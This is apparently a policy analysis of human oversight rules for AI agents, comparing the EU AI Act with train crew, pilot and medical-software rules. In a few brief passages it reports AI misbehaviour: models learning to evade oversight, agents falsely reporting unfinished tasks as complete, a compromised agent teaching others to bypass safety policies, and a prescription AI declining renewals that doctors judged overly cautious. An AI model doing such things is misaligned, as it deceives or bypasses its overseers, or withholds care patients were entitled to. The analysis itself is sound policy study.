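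Once the duty applies, the provider will have to enable a recruiter to interpret the ranking, override it and stop the agent. The employer will have to put a competent person in charge of oversight. Article 14 alone does not require that person to read every rejection. But an unfair rejection can violate an applicant's right to equal treatment and may be hard to reverse, so the provider could decide in its risk assessment that a checkpoint is needed before the email goes out. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

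An AI travel agent searches for flights, chooses a hotel and pays. Travel is not among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and booking software is not a safety component of a regulated product. Article 14 therefore does not require the agent's provider to let anyone stop a purchase, even of a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong week. Nannini and colleagues class the agent as a personal assistant, which is subject only to transparency duties under the Act, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. Someone who uses it to book a family holiday has no deployer duties, because the Act exempts purely personal use. The exemption appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

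The travel agent could still count as high-risk. If its provider advertises it as an assistant for any office task and does not exclude hiring, the European Commission's draft would treat it as high-risk from the start. If an employer adapts it to screen applicants, the employer can become its provider in law and take on the provider's duties. According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general-purpose agents therefore face a choice between excluding sensitive uses in both their contracts and the software, and designing the whole product to meet the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

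An online shop's refund agent would normally fall outside the oversight duty too, unless it took part in decisions about credit or insurance. Most coding agents would also fall outside it, although the evidence of declining oversight is strongest for them. Other EU laws do not fill this gap. Nannini and colleagues think the general law on product safety probably does not cover standalone software. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover it, but its requirements concern cybersecurity, not harm that an agent causes through its normal operation. Companies can therefore still compete by supervising many of their agents less.

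### How standards make oversight testable

To check whether people can "effectively" oversee a system, an inspector needs to know what that means in practice. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed technical standards for high-risk AI. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that any provider following it meets the corresponding legal requirement. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

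A general requirement can be turned into a test, as in the case of an agent that only summarizes emails. A company can instruct the agent not to delete emails, but the underlying model may delete them anyway. Nannini and colleagues argue that such an agent should have permission only to read emails, and that software outside the model should enforce this limit. A tester can order the agent to delete a message and check whether the mail system blocks it.

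The same reasoning applies to oversight, because a model may have learned to evade it. Its training text contains examples of people and organizations evading oversight, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened the behavior. Nannini and colleagues also propose that providers document how autonomous an agent is, whether it continues to learn after sale, and what happens if it acts or fails to act.

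Human overseers are harder to test than the controls they use. A tester can time how quickly a stop button works, but whether a recruiter notices that a system has ranked applicants badly depends on the recruiter's training and workload. A standard could require trials in which reviewers look for planted errors, which would reveal more about how effective the oversight is than checking that a stop button exists.

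The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers record-keeping and transparency. Its text was confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, so they inferred from the Act what it would need to contain. They also cite The Future Society, a nonprofit, which predicted in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only a standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). That standard covers how a provider organizes its compliance work, but it depends on the unfinished standards for much of the technical detail.

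### Agents that delegate to other agents

A hiring agent might use one agent to collect applicants' CVs, another to score them and a third to write the rejections. If the first agent cannot open 200 of the CVs, the recruiter may see a plausible shortlist and never learn that those applicants were not considered. Stopping the hiring agent may not stop the others.

Rules for a single system do not fit such a chain well. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft international standard on oversight assumes a system with clear limits that presents separate results to a reviewer. An assessment of the main agent may also leave out people affected only by the helper agents. Nannini and colleagues also cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete and one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies.

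To connect the companies in a chain, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt from the rule. The rule works best if the provider knows its suppliers before it sells the system, but an agent that chooses its own helpers while it works may pick one from a company that has no contract with the provider.

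Agents can also change after their assessment. A provider must reassess a system if an unplanned change affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues do not think this duty applies when an agent chooses among tools the provider has already tested and documented. It might apply if the agent continues to learn from its work in ways the provider did not assess. The hardest case is an agent that gradually builds up memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. To detect such changes, the provider could save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and compare the agent's behavior with the behavior originally assessed.

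Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace such changes. They present this as the law in April 2026, but the requirements were not due to apply until that August, and the date has since moved to December 2027. Their conclusion is better read as a strict interpretation of what the Act will require, and regulators and courts have not yet tested that interpretation.

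Official guidance has not resolved these problems. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, had published nothing specifically about agents by early 2026. The consulting firm Management Solutions notes that the Commission's draft guidelines from May cover "complex or agentic systems", but the guidelines deal with whether a system is high-risk, not how to oversee it. The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply to examine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing AI agents as a possible topic for future work.

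Spain's data protection authority went further on privacy in February 2026, when it published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents under the GDPR. It confirmed that a company that deploys an agent and decides its purpose remains legally responsible for how the agent handles personal data.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. It set new dates:

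| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The amendment left most of the Act's transparency duties on schedule. They have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Steptoe, so they already cover the travel agent.

The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by citing late standards and national authorities that governments had not yet set up. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much. The standards were far from ready in August 2026. Without them, companies would have had to guess what effective oversight meant, and inspectors would have had no common test. Some companies might have settled for nominal oversight.

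On the other hand, the delay gives employers another 16 months to use hiring agents without these safeguards. The main requirements of Article 14 have been public since 2024, and a provider does not need a technical standard to add a stop button. The delay also disadvantages companies that prepared on time, because they have already paid for oversight that their rivals can postpone.

The Act's exemption for older systems could have a longer effect. It covers high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells just one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the amendment gives providers of Annex III systems 16 more months to qualify for it.

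For example, a hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could still win new customers in 2030 without complying with Article 14, while a rival that starts selling in January 2028 would have to comply from the beginning. This weakens the duty as a minimum standard. Frequent updates to AI agents may limit the problem, since a significant design change ends the exemption, but this rule also gives providers a reason to avoid large improvements, including safer designs. Systems for public authorities get only a temporary exemption and must comply by August 2, 2030.

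The amendment also weakened a broader training duty. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough; they must take measures to support that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level. The Parliament and Council say that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Deployers must still choose competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

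### Penalties

A company that breaks its duties as a deployer of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, notes. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees that also fall below certain financial thresholds, such as €150 million in annual turnover.

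The AI Office became the main supervisor of agents developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, with some exceptions, including for regulated products. If such a company refuses to cooperate or to correct a violation, the office can add penalties for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover.

A retailer with €1 billion in turnover could be fined at most €30 million. If leaving its hiring agent unsupervised would save it €1.5 million, a one-in-twenty chance of that fine would cancel out the saving. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover could be fined at most €3 million, so it would take a one-in-ten chance of that fine to cancel out a saving of €300,000.

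## Minimum crew rules for trains and aircraft

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but generally leaves open how many people must provide it. Crew rules in transport set a number, so an inspector can check compliance by counting. An operator that wants a smaller crew may first have to prove an "equivalent level of safety", meaning that the smaller crew would be at least as safe as the usual one. American railroads have challenged such a test in court, and a European plan to let one airline pilot fly alone during part of a flight has so far failed to meet a similar test.

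### How American train crews shrank

Crews on American trains shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s as technology took over some of the work, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on the current crew rule, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). In a two-person crew, the engineer drives the train, and the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as breakdowns. Some railroads run trains with only an engineer.

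In July 2013 the only crew member on a crude oil train in Quebec parked it for the night and left. The train rolled downhill and derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, where explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to evacuate. The disaster drew regulators' attention to one-person crews, although Canadian investigators could not conclude that the size of the crew had contributed to it. A few months later an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota. One train had a crew of two and the other a crew of three, and crew members helped keep the fire from getting out of control.

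The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates U.S. railroad safety, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group could not agree. In 2016 the agency proposed a minimum of two people per train, with exceptions, while admitting that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Staffing* (2019) withdrew a minimum crew rule that the agency had proposed three years earlier, finding that no crew rule was "necessary or appropriate" for safe operation at that time. The agency said its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws that required larger crews.

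In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down the FRA's withdrawal of its proposal to require two-person crews. It ruled that the FRA had in effect authorized one-person crews nationwide, which nobody could have expected from that proposal. The court also found that the agency had not addressed the safety concerns that most commenters raised. The missing statistics now counted against the railroads' side, because a lack of evidence that one-person crews were dangerous did not show that they were safe.

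The FRA proposed a new rule in 2022. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favor, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public. The agency adopted the rule in April 2024, and it took effect that June.

### Two routes to a one-person crew

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires two crew members by default, an engineer and a second person who is usually a conductor. Both must travel with the train and be able to talk to each other directly. The rule exempts some operations, including certain tourist trains and remote-controlled trains. For other freight trains, the requirements for using a one-person crew depend on the size of the railroad (Class I railroads are the largest, Class II are regional and Class III are small local lines) and on whether the train carries certain hazardous materials.

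| Railroad | Ordinary freight | Specified hazardous materials |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Special approval | Special approval |
| Class II or III, already using one-person crews for that freight for two years | Notice | Notice |
| Class II or III, starting with one-person crews | Notice | Special approval |

Under the notice route, a railroad tells the FRA what it is doing but does not have to wait for permission. It must adopt rules for keeping in touch with the lone crew member and for handling emergencies, such as a derailment or an ambulance stuck at a crossing the train is blocking. It must also fit the locomotive with an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then brakes the train if it detects no activity at the controls for a set time, roughly two minutes at speeds below 20 miles per hour.

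Special approval takes much more work. The railroad's petition must cover 15 topics, including the exact line, the type of track, the maximum speed, the train's weight and the hours one person would work alone. It must also include a risk assessment that lists the hazards of removing the second person and calculates the risk from each before and after the railroad's countermeasures. The FRA publishes the petition, takes public comments for 60 days and grants the petition if the one-person operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people. An approved railroad must report safety data every year.

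The FRA had first proposed a looser test, under which a one-person crew had to be "consistent with railroad safety". A railroad could have met that test by arguing that its trains would be safe enough. Under the final wording, a one-person crew must be at least as safe as a two-person crew, a baseline the FRA considered clearer.

The Federal Railroad Administration normally decides on a petition within 120 days. Under *49 C.F.R. § 218.135*, a petition that the agency has neither granted nor denied by then stays pending, and the railroad may not start running with a smaller crew. The agency can attach conditions to an approval and reopen it later. It has also warned that a company buying a railroad should not assume that it inherits the old owner's permission.

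### Why the court did not require accident statistics

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld it 2 to 1 on August 11, 2026. The railroads argued that Congress allowed the FRA to issue safety rules only "as necessary", so the agency needed proof that a two-person minimum was essential. Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, held that this wording let the agency decide when a rule was needed, so the court had to ask only whether the agency had acted reasonably and explained its decision. The railroads raised their general objection on that point too late, but the majority considered it anyway and rejected it.

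Its main reason was that major rail accidents are rare and can be catastrophic. If the FRA needed statistical certainty, it would have to wait for enough one-person trains to crash. Rosenbaum quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee."

A rough calculation supports this. In 2022 American railroads had 1.34 accidents caused by human error per million train miles. Suppose a small railroad runs 100,000 miles a year with lone engineers who are as accident-prone as the average crew. It would expect one such accident every seven or eight years, and would have a 5% chance of having none in 22 years. It would therefore need about 22 years without such an accident before its record was strong evidence that its lone engineers did better than average. Disasters on the scale of Lac-Mégantic are so much rarer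 that no single railroad could compare crews by counting them.

### The evidence the court accepted

The majority found the agency's four grounds for caution reasonable. The agency cited recent trends: some freight trains were now nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen 41% from 2013 to 2022. It also cited six research reports on the mental demands of running a train and on how crew members work together. It noted that positive train control, which automatically stops trains to prevent some kinds of collisions and derailments, sometimes failed and did not do eight of the conductor's safety tasks. Finally, it relied on accounts from people who had worked on trains or dealt with accidents.

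One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not respond to the train's horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine, and the engineer believed this visual warning saved the child's life. Other commenters described crew members who helped sick colleagues or opened blocked crossings. At one crossing, an ambulance would have waited far longer if the engineer had been alone.

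These accounts are good evidence that a second person can do things a lone engineer cannot, but they don't show how often this matters. The rise in human error is much weaker evidence, because most trains had at least two people on board during those years, as all main-line trains of the Class I railroads still do. The spread of one-person crews probably did not cause the increase, and many of the accidents must have happened with a second person on board.

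Judge Elizabeth Branch argued similarly in dissent that the FRA had not linked the accidents to crew size or named any that a one-person crew had caused. Much of its evidence was not new. The agency had considered the same six reports in 2019 and found that they did not justify a rule. Its source on longer trains was from May 2019 and used data ending in 2017, and a report it cited on new technology was from 2009. Branch would have struck down the rule because the agency had reversed its findings without adequately explaining why.

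The majority answered that the FRA had no earlier policy to reverse, since the Ninth Circuit had voided the 2019 withdrawal. Even if there had been one, the agency could reconsider research that a court had faulted it for playing down. The railroads had offered no evidence that a second crew member made trains less safe or had no effect on safety. With little data on either side, the result depended on who had to prove their case. The agency had to give the court a reasonable explanation, while the rule requires large railroads to prove that a smaller crew is as safe.

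### The missing wages

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate covered alerters, paperwork, risk assessments and government administration, but not the wages of crew members whom railroads would otherwise have cut. The agency reasoned that railroads could avoid those wages by winning approval for one-person crews. The railroads called the lost savings the rule's largest cost.

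The majority held that the railroad safety law did not require the FRA to count them. It also found the railroads' figures unhelpful because they dated from 2016 and were for a stricter proposal that would have banned one-person crews outright for some hazardous cargo. It viewed the claim that the FRA would reject nearly every petition as speculation.

Branch replied that an agency that chooses to add up a rule's costs cannot leave out an obvious one. Railroads must keep paying the second person while they wait for a decision, and permanently if the decision is no. The FRA's lawyer had told the judges that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general practice.

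The dissent is more convincing on this point, at least on the economics. The first railroad to drop the second crew member would save that person's wage, and this saving creates the competitive pressure that a minimum standard is supposed to remove. The rule may well be worth its cost, but an estimate of $6.6 million does not help anyone judge whether it is.

The ruling may not be final. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* describes a request for a rehearing by all the circuit's judges as a likely next step, followed by an appeal to the Supreme Court. The group's research foundation had filed a brief against the rule.

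### Repeal and the first petitions

The largest railroads have also asked the Trump administration to repeal the rule. According to FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*, their trade group called the special approval route "illusory," said the FRA had no data showing that one-person crews were unsafe, and argued that rigid rules held back new technology. It also cited a 2016 estimate by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman that one-person crews would save the railroads $264.7 million over the first ten years. That is about 40 times the FRA's estimate of the rule's entire cost.

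The railroads add that hundreds of smaller lines already use one-person crews successfully. This is relevant but weak evidence about a three-mile train, since small railroads generally have simpler operations. The large railroads have suggested they would station mobile staff along some remote routes and keep two people on some trains with hazardous cargo.

Two small railroads have sought special approval to run trains with one-person crews. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) announced First Coast Railroad's request, and a second notice from the agency with the same title (2026) announced Georgia Central Railway's. The agency published both on April 14, 2026 and took comments until May 14. First Coast's petition was dated May 8, 2025, 11 months before it was made public. Both petitions still appear to be undecided.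 If so, First Coast has waited well over a year for an answer that should normally take four months.

Both railroads want to keep a conductor, who would follow the train by road instead of riding in the locomotive, according to SMART-TD's *Serious concerns raised as two short lines petition for one-person train crews*. SMART-TD, a union that represents train crews and so has jobs at stake, objects that the petitions do not specify how close the conductor must stay. Traffic or bad weather could separate the conductor from the train, and an inspector would struggle to tell at any given moment whether the railroad was complying. The union also asks how someone can safely drive a car while handling radio messages about a train.

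It is fair to expect a risk assessment to answer these questions. Whether the railroads can answer them, and how the FRA responds, will be better evidence of whether the approval route works than either side's predictions.

### One pilot alone during cruise

Aircraft makers have sought a similar change for airliners. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while another rests. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would handle the whole flight. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing, but one would fly alone during cruise while the other rested.

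The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned a study of this idea, published in June 2025. The researchers reviewed the literature, conducted a survey and ran two experiments in flight simulators. Few people took part in the experiments, so the results can reveal ways the arrangement might fail but not how often it would.

One danger is that the lone pilot falls ill or loses consciousness. With two pilots on the flight deck, it takes about 90 seconds for one to notice that the other is incapacitated. A lone pilot has nobody to notice, so the aircraft would have to detect the problem and wake the resting pilot. That pilot might be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and could have to take over an unfamiliar emergency in that state.

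A healthy pilot can also make mistakes that a colleague would catch. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot made an error while diverting to another airport, and no one noticed it until the second pilot returned. The lone pilot was awake, so a device that checks whether a pilot is awake would not have helped.

The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls was as safe as having two. Manufacturers had withheld details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how much those systems would help. Under an equivalent-safety test, this secrecy left the manufacturers' case unproven, but it would have protected them if a regulator had to prove that a lone pilot was dangerous.

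The study also expected the change to bring little economic benefit. This makes it easier for a regulator to wait, since airlines lose little by keeping the second pilot. EASA has since turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology that would assist a crew of two.

### How a similar test could work for software agents

An equivalent-safety test for AI agents would let a company remove a checkpoint only after showing that the agent did at least as well without it. This would be much easier to show for many agents than for trains, because the agents make so many decisions.

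Suppose an online shop's refund agent handles 960 requests a day, and 1% of decisions are still wrong after an employee has checked them. If the agent makes 300 decisions in a row without an error, which would take less than a day, the shop can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. A more realistic trial would allow some errors and test whether the error rate without the employee's check was at most half a percentage point higher than with it. By a standard calculation, that would take about 5,000 decisions with the check and 5,000 without, or ten to eleven days of requests.

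The shop would need careful reviewers to determine the right answer in each case, and it could protect customers during the trial by delaying the agent's decisions until the reviewers had finished. A railroad can't delay the effects of a mistake that derails a train. But the calculation works only for common mistakes. If the worst thing an agent could do is leak every customer's card details, and it might do this once in ten million actions, a two-week trial would probably not reveal the problem. A regulator would then have to rely on a risk assessment, as the FRA does, and on limits that make the disaster impossible or less severe.

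Approvals for agents would also have to be narrow, each covering a particular version of the agent with particular tools and spending limits, and a significant change would have to trigger a new trial. A railroad's petition specifies a line, a speed and a type of cargo, and the locomotive will behave in much the same way next year, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

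Better records would allow later comparisons. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, recommended that accident reports state how many crew members were in the controlling cab. The FRA's form recorded only how many were on the train. A company that runs AI agents could log whether a person reviewed each action, how long the review took and whether it changed the result. Regulators would then have the kind of data that has been missing from the debate over train crews.

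### When the human is only on call

Emergency braking works as a backup for a lone engineer because a stopped train is usually safer than a runaway one. It would not work on an airliner, which cannot stop in midair to wait for a sleeping pilot. Some software agents can stop safely. A refund agent, for example, can leave its requests in a queue, which only delays them. But an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing. A company that wants to replace a constant reviewer with one on call should therefore have to show that its agent can safely pause long enough for that person to understand the problem.

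An employee woken by an alert at three in the morning may be as groggy as the resting pilot. Even a reviewer who is wide awake needs time to find out what the agent has been doing. A test of such an arrangement should measure the time from the first sign of trouble to a good decision, because measuring only the time until the reviewer answers would leave out most of the delay.

Alerts also catch only the problems they are programmed to detect. The railroad alerter responds when an engineer stops moving, but not when the engineer misreads an instruction. Similarly, an automated monitor that looks only for crashes or forbidden commands would miss an AI agent refunding the wrong customers. Before removing a reviewer, a company would have to list the kinds of mistakes the reviewer catches and show what will catch each kind afterwards.

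### What a crew has that a remote reviewer lacks

A crew rule is easy to enforce because each train needs its own crew, but one reviewer can be responsible for a single agent or a thousand. Requiring one human per agent would accomplish little, because a company could make one agent do the work of fifty. A limit on how many decisions each reviewer handles in an hour would be more useful. Railroads have some of the same freedom because the crew rule does not limit train length, so a two-person crew is responsible for far more freight on a three-mile train than on a short one.

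Crew members may also die if their train or aircraft crashes, so they have a strong personal reason to speak up and to refuse an unsafe order. Someone who approves an AI agent's payments from an office faces no such risk. The reviewer may lose more by working slowly than by approving a bad payment, especially if the employer tracks speed and the harm falls on a stranger. Georgia Central's conductor would face a risk between these two, still close to the train but no longer inside it.

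Shared danger gives a crew a reason to be careful, but it does not make them less tired or better at spotting errors, and two-person crews have accidents too. The engineer of the train that ran away into Lac-Mégantic was not on board, so he did not share the danger. Still, a rule that copied only the number of people from a crew rule would leave out this reason to be careful. Employers would have to motivate remote reviewers in other ways, such as by paying them for the errors they find instead of the number of cases they clear, and by protecting those who stop an agent that turns out to have been right.

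## Clinician review as a limit on autonomous medical AI

American health law more often sets who must make a decision, whereas crew rules set how many people must be present. Federal law regulates medical software more strictly if it takes a decision away from a clinician, state laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs, and several states now forbid insurers from letting AI deny care on its own. These rules make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by removing the clinician, but they do much less to stop it from rushing the clinician.

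### When medical software counts as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps diagnose or treat disease can be a device. The makers of many devices need the agency's permission before they can sell them. Congress exempted some software in 2016, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

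1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or sensors, or patterns in such signals.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

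The first two criteria limit the data the software can analyze. A single blood sugar result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that analyzes the stream is therefore a device even if a doctor checks all its output. The other two criteria concern the person who receives the recommendation. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device, although the FDA has separate policies of not enforcing its rules for some low-risk software.

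### What the clinician must be able to check

To meet the fourth criterion, a developer has to give the clinician supporting information along with the software's answer. The FDA recommends stating what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. The developer should also explain in plain language how it built and tested the software, and the software should flag missing or unusual patient data. The agency expects this even if the software is complex or proprietary.

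In one FDA example, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion if it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match them and reports any missing test results. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, suggests what to do after a mammogram but does not disclose which information it took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced its advice. A doctor must accept or reject the advice without knowing the reasons for it, so the program is a device.

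Clinicians also need time to review the software's reasoning. The FDA considers this unlikely in urgent decisions, so it does not accept that software for such decisions can meet the fourth criterion. Automation bias can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared, and the agency considers both errors more likely under time pressure.

### What changed in January 2026

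The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The agency still considers a specific output or directive a failure of the third criterion, since the software should inform a clinician's judgment and not direct it. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. For example, a program may now recommend a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment.

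The FDA also moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. This limits its new tolerance for single recommendations, which applies only to software that meets the other criteria. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can qualify, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours remains a device.

The law firm Covington does not regard the revision as a fundamental move toward deregulation, noting in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency kept many of its existing policies. That seems right as a matter of law, but the change could make it easier for oversight to become nominal in practice, because a doctor has to choose from a list of three drugs but can accept a single suggestion with one click. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA could withdraw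 its tolerance without a new law.

### The price of removing the clinician

Suppose a developer builds an AI agent that reads patients' records and selects blood pressure drugs. In one version, the agent shows a doctor its recommendation and reasons, and the doctor writes the prescription. If the agent meets all four criteria, the developer can sell this version without FDA review. In another version, the agent sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy. This version replaces the doctor's judgment, so it is a device, and the developer may have to prove its safety and effectiveness to the FDA, spending money and time that it would save by keeping the doctor.

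The hospital that buys the agent still has to pay a doctor to check its prescriptions. In a hypothetical example, if a check takes two minutes and a doctor costs $150 an hour, each check costs $5. Suppose FDA permission to sell a version that needs no doctor costs the developer $2 million, and hospitals will pay up to $5 more per prescription for that version. At $5, the developer recovers its money after 400,000 prescriptions. The incentive to keep a clinician is probably weakest for the most heavily used software, because the savings from removing one grow with every decision, while much of the cost of getting permission is fixed.

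The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and sets few requirements for what they actually do. A hospital could give its doctors ten seconds to review each recommendation without obviously turning the software into a medical device. Researchers have also compared AI alone, doctors alone and the two together to see whether a doctor's check improves the result.

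### Utah's prescription-renewal trial

State licensing laws are a second barrier to autonomous medical AI. Utah has lowered it for a few companies through a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes some rules for approved, supervised trials. The best-known participant is Doctronic, a telehealth company whose AI renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to another 12.

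To renew a prescription through Doctronic's AI system, a patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks the prescription against a national database of pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in the patient's health. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated or suspicious cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment or change an existing one.

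Doctors review less as the trial goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors must review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, doctors review the AI's decisions before they take effect. In phase two they review every case afterward, and in phase three they review only a sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review them all. The state can approve changes to the plan, but only in writing.

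If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month, doctors would have to review all 10,000 in phase two but only 500 to 1,000 in phase three. Doctronic would then have a large cost advantage over telehealth companies that still pay a doctor to approve each renewal.

The agreement lists measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but does not specify the score needed to advance. In its plan, Doctronic promises "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care, a standard much like the equivalent-safety test for train crews. Without a pass mark, the state has wide discretion to decide when the company has met that standard.

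Utah also agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic or against doctors whose names appear on its renewals but who rely on the AI and never deal with the patient. Patients can still sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. That would give Doctronic a reason to keep checking renewals after the state stops requiring it.

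### The drugs and the missing records

Doctronic's system can renew about 190 common drugs, including birth control and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Before the launch, the company cut more drugs from the list on the recommendation of outside doctors and pharmacists.

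Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards still objected to some of the remaining drugs. In response, the AI policy office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal and requiring a doctor's visit after about 90 days and up-to-date laboratory results. It also proposed a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic. These proposals suggest that the original list included more drugs that need monitoring than the state had intended.

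A related problem is that the pharmacy database the system uses shows which drugs a patient has received, but not recent test results, hospital visits or new diagnoses. A patient may not mention newly discovered kidney disease or realize that it matters for a blood pressure drug. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in treating long-term conditions, which is the work Doctronic does.

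Even so, the office decided against requiring access to full medical records for every renewal. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline. The office noted that doctors and pharmacists often renew drugs without full records too. In Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude the people who would benefit most. The comparison with pharmacists is reasonable, but a pharmacist giving a one-time emergency refill can talk to the patient in person and may know them, while an AI system that renews the same drug every 90 days has neither advantage.

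### The first five months

In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it.

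The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and sent them to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and judged the other 31%, or about nine of every 100 requests, overly cautious. Of the 72 renewals the system recommended per 100 requests, the first doctor approved about 65, the second doctor approved about four more, and neither approved the last two or so.

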